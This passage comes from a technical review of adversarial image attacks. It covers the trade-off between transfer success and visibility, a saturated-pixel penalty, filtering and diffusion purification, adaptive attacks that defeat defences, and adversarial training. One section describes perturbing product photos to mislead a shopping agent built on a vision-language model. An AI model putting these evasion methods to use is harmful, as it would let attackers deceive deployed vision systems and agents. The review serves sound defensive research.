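| RFA | 81.1% | 73.3% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| CDA | 97.8% | 82.1% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 |

The overall pattern fits their conclusion, but DI is an important exception. It transferred much better than PGD with almost the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, although its FID was about twice as high. DI also beat MI on every undefended network and scored better on every visibility measure except FID. So even at a single budget, attacks that transferred better were not always more visible.

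The PSNR column shows how differently the attacks used the same budget. If every value changed by the full 16/255, PSNR would be about 24 dB. CDA came close, with a typical change of nearly 16/255 per value, compared with about 15/255 for MI and only 10/255 for PGD and DI.

Zhao and colleagues also showed pairs of attacked images to ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples. For each of 3,000 pairs, a student chose the image with the higher visual quality or answered "similar". Images from attacks that use a generator, such as CDA, ranked lowest. The pairs came from only ten photographs, and the students judged relative quality, so the study does not show which perturbations people would notice.

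Another test measured how often a network could identify which of 24 attacks had made an image. The network was right in 60% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing, and was always right on the generator attacks. An investigator could therefore trace some perturbations to their method even if a casual viewer missed them.

### Coarse patterns and the purifier

Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service. Simple preprocessing did little to stop them. Adversarial training held most attacks to a success rate of 22% to 26%, barely above the defended network's 22% error rate on unaltered images. RFA, which had used a similar network as its surrogate, reached 62%.

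Against DiffPure, the diffusion-based purifier of Nie and colleagues, PGD succeeded on 13.1% of images, but CDA succeeded on 62.0% and RFA on 69.4%. CDA makes "semantic" perturbations, which are coarse, structured patterns rather than fine grain. DiffPure relies on random noise to remove an attack, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this works much better on fine grain than on coarse patterns.

An older purifier, NRP, had the opposite weakness. Its developers trained it on semantic perturbations, and it cut CDA's success rate to 3.9%, but PGD still succeeded on 78.9% of images. A success rate against one defence therefore doesn't show how strong an attack is in general, because a different defence can reverse the ranking.

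### Comparing attacks at equal success

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues argue that transfer and imperceptibility appear to conflict only because every attack is tested at the same budget. PGD images look clean at 16/255 partly because the attack rarely succeeds at that budget.

In tests of each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, stronger attacks matched PGD's success rate of about 32% at much smaller budgets, where they also scored better than PGD on the visibility measures.

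To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM (the same attack as MI) needed a budget of 22/255, while the more recent MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. MDCSMEF averages gradients from points around the current image and searches for regions where the loss stays high, so that small differences between networks matter less.

Dai and colleagues also compared attacks designed for stealth with two strong attacks to which they had added their own penalty. This time the surrogate was a vision transformer, and they matched the attacks at a success rate of about 63%. PS Attack, which uses a map of where people are likely to notice changes, had an LPIPS of 0.320. Two other stealth attacks, TESSER and CAME, had 0.162 and 0.156. With the penalty, MDCSMEF had 0.113, and OPS, a transfer attack that averages gradients over many transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image, had 0.042.

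Starting from a strong attack therefore hid the perturbation better than adding stealth to a weaker one. The 0.042 reflects both the strength of OPS and the added penalty, so it does not measure the penalty's effect alone.

### A penalty on saturated pixels

An attack like PGD, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, pushes a pixel value to the limit if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Momentum makes the sign more stable, so more values probably end up at the limit. Dai and colleagues attribute coloured speckles and halos around edges to these values.

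Their method, ST, keeps the budget and adds a penalty on the largest change:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · ‖δ‖∞ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm depends only on the largest entry, which makes it awkward to use directly when thousands of values are tied at the limit. ST therefore rewrites the penalty with a second list of numbers, z:

λ · ‖δ‖∞ = the largest possible value of z₁δ₁ + … + z_nδ_n, if |z₁| + … + |z_n| ≤ λ.

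For example, if δ = (0.06, −0.02, 0.03) and λ = 2, the sum is largest when all the weight in z is on the largest change, 0.06. Then z = (2, 0, 0) and the sum is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12.

ST improves δ and this second list in turn. Let u be the direction in which the original attack would move, and v the current version of z. Each round computes

δ_new = Π(δ + αu − αv)

v_new = P(v + β(2δ_new − δ)).

Π brings the image back within the budget, as in PGD. P shrinks the entries of v until their absolute values add up to no more than λ, and sets the smallest to zero. Changes that stay large for several rounds are therefore pulled back more and more strongly towards the original image, while small changes are pulled back only a little. The original attack still chooses its direction as before, and the extra step takes almost no time.

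The table shows the effect at 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DIM is DI combined with momentum, and GRA averages gradients from nearby images.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | Success with ST | LPIPS with ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 32.3% | 0.128 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 44.2% | 0.198 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 57.2% | 0.220 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 75.2% | 0.213 |
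| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 83.0% | 0.199 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 95.7% | 0.257 |

ST barely changed the attacks' success rates but lowered LPIPS by an average of 17% across these six attacks and a seventh. The reduction ranged from 31% for MI-FGSM to 7% for MDCSMEF. On the vision transformer, where Dai and colleagues tested three attacks, it averaged only 7%.

The largest change usually stayed at 16/255 even with the penalty, but Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values changed by that much. The PSNR figures fit this explanation, since the typical change for MI-FGSM fell from about 11.5/255 to 8.6/255. The penalty does not appear to be equivalent to a smaller budget, because plain MI-FGSM with smaller budgets did worse than the ST version at the same success rate.

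Together, the two studies also suggest that momentum accounts for much of the visibility. DI without momentum had nearly the same LPIPS as PGD in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and DIM had nearly the same LPIPS as MI-FGSM here. Resizing the image before computing each gradient seems to improve transfer without making the perturbation much more visible.

### How well the two claims hold up

Dai and colleagues are right that testing at a single budget can't show whether two goals conflict. But their results also show that each attack succeeds more often with a larger budget. MDCSMEF succeeded about 50% of the time at 6/255 and 81% at 16/255. MI-FGSM gained only seven percentage points when its budget rose from 16/255 to 22/255. An attacker who already uses the best available method can succeed more often only by making a more visible change.

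Their success rates are averages over seven target networks and the surrogate, which almost every attack fools. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its 32% average would correspond to about 22% on the other seven networks, while OPS would stay near 96%. Including the surrogate therefore raises the success rates of weak attacks most. It probably has little effect on how attacks rank when compared at equal success rates, as long as they all fool the surrogate about equally often.

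The choice of λ is a more serious weakness. For each attack, Dai and colleagues chose the value that gave the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used to report their results. The 17% is therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

Neither study asked people to compare attacks at equal success rates. Dai and colleagues used no human judges, and the students in the other study saw only images made at 16/255. Without such a test, the answer depends on which automatic measure is used. At 16/255, MDCSMEF was less visible than MI-FGSM on six of nine measures and succeeded almost twice as often. By FID, however, the more often an attack succeeded, the more visible it was, across all seven attacks.

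FID may exaggerate the conflict between attack strength and low visibility. It compares images using features from an Inception network, which is a classifier. An attack that misleads many classifiers is likely to change those features even if people see little difference. LPIPS also uses network features and may share this weakness to a lesser degree.

Tao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ST, found similarly mixed results at a budget of 8/255. FID mostly rose with the success rate. PGD misled Inception-v3 on 20.5% of images with an FID of 13, while NCS misled it on 62.8% with an FID of 61. But PGN succeeded more often than RAP (59.5% against 50.3%) with a lower FID (56 against 68). NCS also took 288 seconds in a timing test where MI-FGSM took 21, so some of the improvement in the trade-off between success and FID comes from extra computation.

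Tuning can also change how attacks compare. *DASH* (2025) found that the old Carlini–Wagner attack, with carefully chosen settings, succeeded on 84% of images on average from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs. AdvAD, a newer attack designed to be imperceptible, reached 79%. The older attack's similarity scores were also competitive. Zhao and colleagues report that the VT attack beat the DI attack by 68.6% to 65.4% when VT used 20 altered copies of the image per step and DI used one. With 20 copies each, DI won by 76.5% to 68.6%.

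In medical imaging, a much larger perturbation budget may barely improve an attack's success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested seven attacks on four sets of medical images and found only a weak correlation between success and SSIM, PSNR or the L2 norm. Increasing the budget sixteenfold raised transfer success on convolutional networks from 75.5% to 79.0%, while image quality fell considerably. When the gain is this small, an attacker loses little by choosing a faint perturbation.

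### Spreading out an L1 attack

The white-box attacks of Shirian and colleagues, which cap the change to each value as well as the L1 norm, give separate evidence that strong attacks often change pixels more than they need to. On ImageNet, the APGD attack succeeded against ResNet-50 on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255, which reduced its median LPIPS by 68%. A cap of 8/255 lowered the FMN attack's success rate by about one percentage point and its LPIPS by 38%.

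The attack must apply the cap while searching for a perturbation. On CIFAR10, with a cap of 16/255, APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it applied the cap throughout the search, but on only 47% when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished perturbation. For FMN, the rates were 92% and 4%. Clipping afterwards removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate elsewhere.

Against a vision transformer, APGD even succeeded more often with a cap of 32/255 (78.8%) than without a cap (63.5%). A cap only removes options, so the uncapped search must have missed perturbations that were available to it. Measured frontiers therefore show what an attack found with a given amount of computation, and the best possible frontier may be higher.

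Some defended networks left less room to limit the perturbations without weakening the attack. On one adversarially trained transformer, every cap that Shirian and colleagues tested reduced APGD's success by more than 5% of its original level. They also do not claim that people would fail to notice the capped perturbations.

### Transformations used only to compute gradients

Many of the strongest transfer attacks use warps, rotations or resizing, but they don't produce a warped or rotated image. They transform a temporary copy, compute the gradient

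g = ∇ₓL(T(x′), y),

and use it to adjust the pixels of the untransformed image x′. The final result is still x + δ within an L∞ budget. DI and DIM work this way, and so does the translation-invariant attack of Dong and colleagues, which replaces many shifted copies with a blurred gradient.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings, mainly with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Average success rates across 13 networks and defences, including the surrogate, were 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 49.6% for DIM and 91.2% for OPS. DeCoWA, which computes gradients on elastically warped copies of the image, averaged 74.4%. Against images protected by DiffPure, OPS succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM.

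The benchmark measures only attack success, so it can't show how strength trades off against visibility. Wang and colleagues say DiffAttack, which alters an image through a diffusion model, sacrifices transferability to be less perceptible. Its success rate averaged 48.2%, but they did not measure how visible its changes were.

DeCoWA warps only temporary copies of the image, so its perturbation need not look like the difference between an image and a warped version of it. The success of DeCoWA and OPS is therefore evidence that transformations help an attacker find gradients that transfer, but not that warped or filtered images are harder to notice.

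### What carries over to warps and filters

The same comparison works for attacks that produce a real warp. These attacks also have a frontier, but the horizontal axis should show how far the pixels move or how often people notice the change. An L∞ budget would be misleading because a quarter-pixel shift at a sharp edge can exceed it without being visible.

ST's penalty is less likely to carry over to a warp-like pattern, because the largest changes in such a pattern occur at hard edges and the penalty would reduce exactly those changes. The result might score better on LPIPS but look less like movement. A penalty on displacement, or on differences between neighbouring displacements as in stAdv, suits a warp better.

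The gains in the table also don't show that an attack could imitate a warp without losing strength. Forcing an additive pattern to resemble a warp reduces the first-order gain in loss, because the pattern can't make full use of flat areas. ST doesn't require the perturbation to resemble a warp.

For filter-like perturbations, filter strength plays the same role as the perturbation budget. FilterFool transferred better with stronger filters, but these also changed the photograph more, so it shows the same trade-off between visibility and attack strength as the other attacks. Results at a single filter strength can therefore mislead, just as results at a single L∞ budget can. ACE's large lead in transfer over an additive attack was misleading in this way, because the additive attack was limited to 2/255.

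Zhao, Liu and Larson came closest to a fair human test. They roughly matched the transfer rates of four colour attacks, then asked people which images they preferred. Among these attacks, the more effective method did not look worse. cAdv, the most successful against the surrogate, came first in the preference ranking, and ColorFool, the least successful, came last.

Even cAdv's images failed to pass as real in the SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues. The study tested each attack only at its published settings, so it doesn't show how much less often each attack would succeed if its images had to pass as real.

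## Do these perturbations survive filtering and purification of the input?

Compressing, blurring or rescaling an image often removes a fine adversarial pattern, while a coarse change such as a broad colour shift tends to survive. But attackers who know about the filter can account for it when they compute the perturbation, and simple filters then offer almost no protection. Purifiers based on diffusion models protect better, though much less than early tests suggested, and they are least effective against warps.

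### How filters remove fine patterns

If a perturbation adds 4/255 to one pixel and subtracts 4/255 from the next in a checkerboard pattern, a smoothing filter that averages each 3 × 3 square combines five changes of one sign with four of the other, leaving a ninth of the original change. If the checkerboard's squares are four pixels wide, 44% of the change remains on average. A uniform brightening of 4/255 passes through unchanged.

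JPEG has a similar effect because it rounds fine wave patterns more coarsely than broad ones. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the one-pixel checkerboard has a strength of about 26 in the finest wave pattern of each 8 × 8 block. JPEG's standard rounding step for that pattern is 99 at quality 50, so in a flat area the strength rounds to 0. The uniform brightening has a strength of 32 in the broadest pattern, where the step is 16, so it survives in full. JPEG usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so fine colour noise should disappear sooner than fine brightness noise, while a broad tint should remain.

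Bit-depth reduction removes small changes in pixel value, whatever their spatial scale. Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight levels about 36/255 apart. A change of 4/255 disappears unless it pushes a value past the midpoint between two levels, which happens to about one value in nine if the values are evenly spread. Those values jump by about 36/255, so rounding can also magnify a perturbation. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examines another way compression might strengthen attacks, through its effect on the boundaries between a classifier's categories.

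Random cropping and resizing leave the perturbation in the image but move and stretch it, so it no longer lines up with the positions the attacker computed it for.

Measurements support the claim that coarse patterns survive compression and filtering better than fine ones. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) took 50 images containing perturbations meant to disrupt image-generator training and compressed them with JPEG at quality 25. Before compression, the changes to the pixel values clustered around two sizes. Afterwards they followed a bell curve, as random errors would. *Checkerboard* (2026) studied backdoor triggers, which are patterns planted in training images so that a classifier later responds to them. Filtering out fine detail suppressed a one-pixel checkerboard, while a coarser one stayed much more effective. The coarse perturbation that *MetaCloak-JPEG*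 adds to photos kept its structure at JPEG qualities of 75 and 50.

In the FilterFool tests, the colour attacks ColorFool and SemanticAdv withstood JPEG compression much better than the additive attack BIM. This is the best direct evidence on colour shifts. Both attacks also change pixels much more than BIM does, so the coarseness of their changes may explain only part of the difference.

### Early success against attackers who ignored the filter

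*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested cropping, reduction to 3-bit colour, JPEG compression at quality 75 and two more elaborate methods. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds a new image that fits them while varying as little as possible between neighbouring pixels. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, so no pixel comes directly from the attacker. It chooses close matches from a database of one million patches.

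The researchers computed four kinds of attack on an undefended ResNet-50 and then applied the transformations to the attacked images. The network classified 76% of clean images correctly. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, while the more elaborate methods, total variation minimisation and quilting, gave it for 30% to 40%. Training networks on transformed images helped considerably. An Inception-v4 network that combined cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting classified at least 70% of attacked images correctly, compared with 75% of clean ones.

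In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network but still didn't know about the transformation. Accuracy fell to between 31% and 50% with cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting, while JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences. Guo and colleagues argued that total variation minimisation and quilting would also be difficult for an attacker who knew about them, because both are random and hard to differentiate, but they didn't test this.

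In 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested a JPEG-defended ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. PGD images computed on the undefended network with a budget of 2/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 15%. The researchers then attacked JPEG and the classifier together using SPSA, which needs no gradient from either, and accuracy fell to 0%. They tested other defences in the same way. The table compares each defence's accuracy in the earlier style of test with its accuracy when the attack included the defence.

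| Defence | Budget | Earlier style of test | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, ImageNet | 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| Trained denoising network, ImageNet | 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier, CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 75% | 10% |

The denoising network had won a 2017 defence competition, but ordinary PGD defeated it once attackers computed the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier. Uesato and colleagues attacked only the JPEG defence among those Guo and colleagues had tested, but argued that the same reasoning applied to the others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated total variation minimisation and quilting the same year by combining BPDA and EOT.

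### What an adaptive test requires

Any attack can show that a defence has failed, but a failed attack says little about a defence unless it would have found adversarial images if they existed. An adaptive test therefore has to meet several conditions:

- The attack includes the defence at every step. It uses exact gradients where possible, and otherwise a surrogate gradient or a search that needs none.
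- If the defence is random, the attack averages over many random draws. The researchers then score the finished images on new draws.
- The attack runs until further steps stop lowering accuracy.
- Accuracy falls towards zero as the budget becomes very large.

Even a thorough test gives only an upper limit on a defence's accuracy, since a better attack may lower it further.

### How diffusion purification works

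DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, adds random noise to an image x:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z.

Here z is standard random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t rises. A diffusion model then removes the noise gradually. In the version that Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, write out for separate steps, each one computes

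x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · n̂) + σ_t · z′.

Here, n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, α_t is the factor for a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of these factors. The last term adds a little fresh noise.

If ᾱ_t is 0.8, the noise has a typical size of about 64/255 per value relative to the image, which is 16 times a perturbation of 4/255. The noise swamps a fine adversarial pattern, and a model trained on ordinary photographs has little tendency to recreate it.

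Noise hides broad changes less effectively than fine ones. Averaged over a square of 16 × 16 pixels, the noise is only about 4/255, so a uniform shift of that size is still detectable. A slightly lighter patch also looks plausible in a photograph, so the denoiser may well keep it. This would explain why the coarse CDA patterns in Zhao and colleagues' comparison survived DiffPure far more often than PGD's fine-grained ones.

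A warp or blur is hard to remove for a different reason. If an attacker moves the edge of a road sign, the edge is still in its new place after noise is added, so denoising redraws it there. Enough noise to hide the shift could also hide what the sign shows. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *NAPPure* that the residual of a warp can have such a large norm that a purifier allowing additive changes of that size might turn the image into one from another category.

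DiffPure's accuracy against additive attacks is much lower than first reported. The original evaluation used an approximate gradient to save memory. Du and colleagues instead store only the intermediate images and recompute one step at a time during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. Their attack averages gradients over 20 random draws.

On CIFAR10, an attack using exact gradients with a budget of 8/255 reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 43%, compared with the 71% originally reported. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 22%, compared with 41%. The samples were small, at 510 and 100 images respectively. When an attack on the same CIFAR10 images treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, accuracy was 86%, so the choice of gradient alone can double the defence's measured accuracy.

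### NAPPure: estimating the image and the transformation together

NAPPure, published in October 2025, tries to undo the transformation. It assumes that an attacker produced the image x_adv by applying a known type of transformation f, with unknown settings θ, to an unknown clean image x. It then searches for the most probable combination of x and θ by minimising

average of ‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(θ) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − f(x, θ)‖².

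D is a diffusion model's denoiser. The first term is small when the estimated image looks like the model's training photographs. The middle term penalises large transformations, and the last is small when transforming the estimated image reproduces the attacked one. NAPPure starts with the attacked image and no transformation, then updates x and θ in turn, usually for 500 rounds.

For blur, θ is a small grid of weights, and a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere leaves the image unchanged. For warps, θ is a displacement for every pixel. A patch that covers part of the image has a pattern, position and size. Position and size have no usable gradient, so Nan and colleagues train a small network to approximate the patching step.

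The table shows accuracy under attack on GTSRB (German road signs), CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Each pair of columns compares DiffPure (run with a newer diffusion model) and NAPPure.

| Attack | GTSRB: DiffPure | GTSRB: NAPPure | CIFAR10: DiffPure | CIFAR10: NAPPure | ImageNet: DiffPure | ImageNet: NAPPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.5% | 86.9% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Warp | 21.9% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 48.2% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
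| Patch | 46.3% | 74.2% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| Additive | 60.7% | 83.2% | 79.1% | 82.8% | 46.9% | 60.2% |

DiffPure did worst against warps on all three datasets, and NAPPure improved on it most clearly there. DiffPure's drop may be partly due to the size of the warps, which could move pixels up to 3 positions in CIFAR10 images only 32 pixels wide. NAPPure's gain against blur nearly vanished on ImageNet. Another purifier, which raises the image's likelihood directly without modelling the warp, reached 18.0% against ImageNet warps, so NAPPure's lead over the best alternative was small.

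Nan and colleagues also gave NAPPure an advantage by setting it up for the type of attack it would face and tuning its penalties separately for each type. A version that allows for all four types at once had 37.4% accuracy against warps on GTSRB but only 25.4% on CIFAR10, barely above DiffPure. It did better against attacks that combined all four types on GTSRB, with 54.5% accuracy compared with 30.0% for DiffPure.

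All these accuracies may be too high. Nan and colleagues measured 79% accuracy for DiffPure against additive attacks on CIFAR10, while Du and colleagues measured 43% at the same budget using exact gradients. The studies used different diffusion models and images, but the gap suggests that the attacks on NAPPure also missed many adversarial images.

### Purifying a warp that is really an added pattern

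Nan and colleagues tested true warps but not additive patterns that imitate them. If an attacker adds the linear pattern ∇x · τ for a very small displacement τ, the result is almost the same as a warped image, and NAPPure's warp version should be able to find displacements that reproduce it. But clipping can produce colours that no warp could. NAPPure then either leaves part of the pattern in the estimated image or fails to reconstruct the input exactly. The same applies to the extra pattern r that FilterFool adds to its imitation of a filter.

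The warp version also has a problem with small budgets. A budget of 8/255 lets a sharp edge move by only a small fraction of a pixel. A photograph looks just as natural with the edge in either place, so the likelihood term does little to move the edge back.

Ordinary purification may work better against these perturbations than against warps. Nan and colleagues show that the additive version of NAPPure reduces to ordinary purification if all perturbations are equally likely in advance, and both DiffPure and NAPPure did much better against small additive changes than against warps. An attacker who fits a warp into a small additive budget may therefore lose the advantage warps have against purifiers. Testing this would require an adaptive attack restricted to warp-like patterns, because these patterns concentrate at edges and could be harder to remove than ordinary additive noise.

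### Compression that fills in realistic detail

Neural networks can also compress images, and some of these codecs replace discarded detail with plausible texture. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) proposed learned compression as a defence. In August 2025, Räber, Aczel and colleagues from the same group tested the idea more rigorously in *Keep It Real*, comparing codecs that stay numerically close to the original with codecs trained to produce realistic detail.

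The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, while CRDR and MRIC have an adjustable level of realism. The last column gives the strongest attack tried on each codec, using ten steps.

| Codec | No attack | Attack ignores the codec | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
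| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |

JPEG looked almost perfect as a defence until the attack included it. Even an attack that includes the defence can fail if the gradient is uninformative, as happened with Hyperprior. An attack through Hyperprior's own gradient left 78% accuracy even with 400 steps and a budget of 16/255, and replacing that gradient with random numbers worked about as well. Using the gradient of a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior brought accuracy down to 1% at 4/255. Learned copies had failed against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, so their usefulness evidently depends on the defence.

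Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides some genuine robustness. The realistic codecs did better in every pair, and a plot of the loss around attacked images was no more jagged for CRDR at high realism than at low. But ten attack steps were too few to measure how much protection remained. With 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy fell to 19% for high-realism CRDR and 8% for the low-realism version, which is 31% and 17% of their accuracy on clean images. At 16/255, both fell to nearly 1%.

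The perturbations that survived the codecs mostly followed the edges of objects. Warp-like patterns also concentrate there, though Räber and colleagues didn't restrict their attacks to warps.

### Attacking a purifier without knowing which one

An attacker doesn't always need access to the exact purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed additive perturbations through a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them against eight other purifiers. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to those eight purifiers.

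With a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD succeeded on 6.0% of images protected by DiffPure and 19.4% of those protected by JPEG at quality 20. The new attack raised these rates to 63.6% and 82.2%, and it succeeded on 94.2% of images smoothed with a 5 × 5 average. Success depended heavily on the surrogate, and perturbations computed through the smoothing filter misled the DiffPure-protected classifier on only 7.4% of images. Patterns that survive a strong purifier often survive a weak one, but the reverse is much less likely.

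Attackers can also prepare for a range of compression settings. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language model that answers questions about text in photographs. Perturbations designed to withstand JPEG qualities from 60 to 95 were less effective at quality 20, where the model kept 67% accuracy. Adding an attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57%.

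Lin and colleagues also tested a shopping agent that chooses among five products on a web page. They perturbed the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, enough to be visible, to make the agent choose it. Against attacks that ignored the defence, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages with JPEG at quality 60 and on 87.5% with a diffusion purifier. When the attacks accounted for the defence, these figures fell to 8.3% and 57.5%. Adding more noise to most of the page raised the purifier's figure to 80.8%, but increased the accuracy lost on clean pages from 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points.

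Some of these attacks used coarse patterns, and a median of 91% of their energy (the sum of the squared changes) remained in the photo after diffusion purification. Yet the model chose correctly on most of the purified pages, so a coarse pattern can survive almost intact and no longer mislead the model.

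## Does adversarial training protect against perturbations derived from transformations?

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kinds of change it trains on. These include warp-like patterns that stay within the usual limit on pixel changes, but usually not actual warps. Training on small pixel changes still gives some protection against very small warps. Training on several kinds of change, or on changes within a limit on perceptual distance, protects against more perturbations but usually lowers accuracy.

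### The set of changes a network trains on

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attacker can cause by replacing a photograph with an image from an allowed set. Mądry and colleagues allow every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. Their training doesn't reward the network for correct answers on images outside this set.

Shifting the row of four pixels used earlier to explain warps by 0.05 pixel keeps it within a budget of 8/255, so adversarial training with that budget covers the shift. A shift of a quarter of a pixel exceeds the budget, although it looks just as harmless. Strong photo filters also exceed it. This fits the finding that FilterFool's gamma version fooled a ResNet50 trained on BIM images on more than half of the images.

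If a network correctly classifies every image in S(x), no warp-like pattern within the budget can fool it, because adding the pattern to x gives an image in S(x). No network achieves this for all photographs, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. Accuracy on CIFAR10 has risen from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 to at least 71.1% at a budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, lists a network from 2023 first with that score.

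An attacker limited to warp-like patterns within 8/255 should do no better against that network than AutoAttack, and probably worse, because imitating a warp uses up part of the perturbation budget. But the 71.1% figure does not measure robustness to real warps or filters.

The protection also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared defended CIFAR10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found the defended ones 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate. On ImageNet, the defended networks it compared were 26% to 64% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255.

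### A faint additive attack for comparison

An attack doesn't have to imitate a transformation to be both faint and effective against adversarially trained networks. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, borrowed the mathematics of diffusion models but not the models themselves. Their attack adds fixed random noise to a photograph and removes it over 1,000 steps, which would normally give back the original. At each step, AdvAD estimates the final image, computes which changes would make the classifier doubt the correct label, and adjusts the noise slightly in that direction. The result is

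x_adv = x + λ₁δ₁ + … + λ_Tδ_T,

where each δ_t is the adjustment at one step and λ_t is its weight. The adjustments shrink as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label, so the total stays small. Against an undefended ResNet-50, AdvAD succeeded on 99.7% of images with an average largest change of about 2.6/255.

Li and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and succeeded on 75.3% of images on average. The rate ranged from 98.9% on an older Inception-v3 to 60.2% on a Swin transformer. The table compares AdvAD with AdvDrop, which removes detail by compression, and PerC-AL, which minimises the perceptual colour distance.

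| Attack | Swin, ordinary | Swin, adversarially trained | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarially trained | Average over four trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 97.2% | 31.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% | 58.7% |
| PerC-AL | 95.6% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 7.0% | 40.3% |
| AdvAD | 100.0% | 60.2% | 100.0% | 62.7% | 75.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the success of all three attacks on the Swin network. PerC-AL had a success rate of only 7.0% on the adversarially trained ConvNeXt, but it hardly worked on the ordinary version either, so this result is not evidence of protection. AdvDrop's link to compression gave it no advantage over AdvAD on these two networks, even though AdvDrop changed images more in the tests on undefended networks.

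AdvAD's perturbation budget was 8/255, twice the 4/255 at which RobustBench tests ImageNet networks. A network trained at 4/255 would not have been trained on AdvAD's larger perturbations, so the 75.3% figure doesn't show how often the attack succeeds when its perturbations stay within the training budget.

### How far pixel training protects against warps

*Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) sets a separate limit for warps, under which no point may move more than 0.3 pixel, or about 1% of the width of a CIFAR10 image. Its attack works like PGD but adjusts displacements instead of pixel values. It scales the gradient at each point to length 1, keeping only the direction, just as FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel.

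They also trained a network on images with both kinds of change:

min over θ of the average of [ max over τ and δ of L(θ, warp(x, τ) + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, τ for the displacement field and δ for the additive pattern. The field and the pattern have separate limits. In each round, the attack updates the field, recomputes the gradient on the newly warped image and then updates the pattern. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 with the pattern limited to 8/255.

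| Trained on | Unaltered | Additive attack | Warp | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Additive changes | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both together | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |

Training on additive changes alone raised accuracy against warps from almost zero to 45.6%. Training on warps helped less against additive changes. Zhang and Wang conclude that the two kinds of change partly overlap, which makes sense because a warp also changes pixel values.

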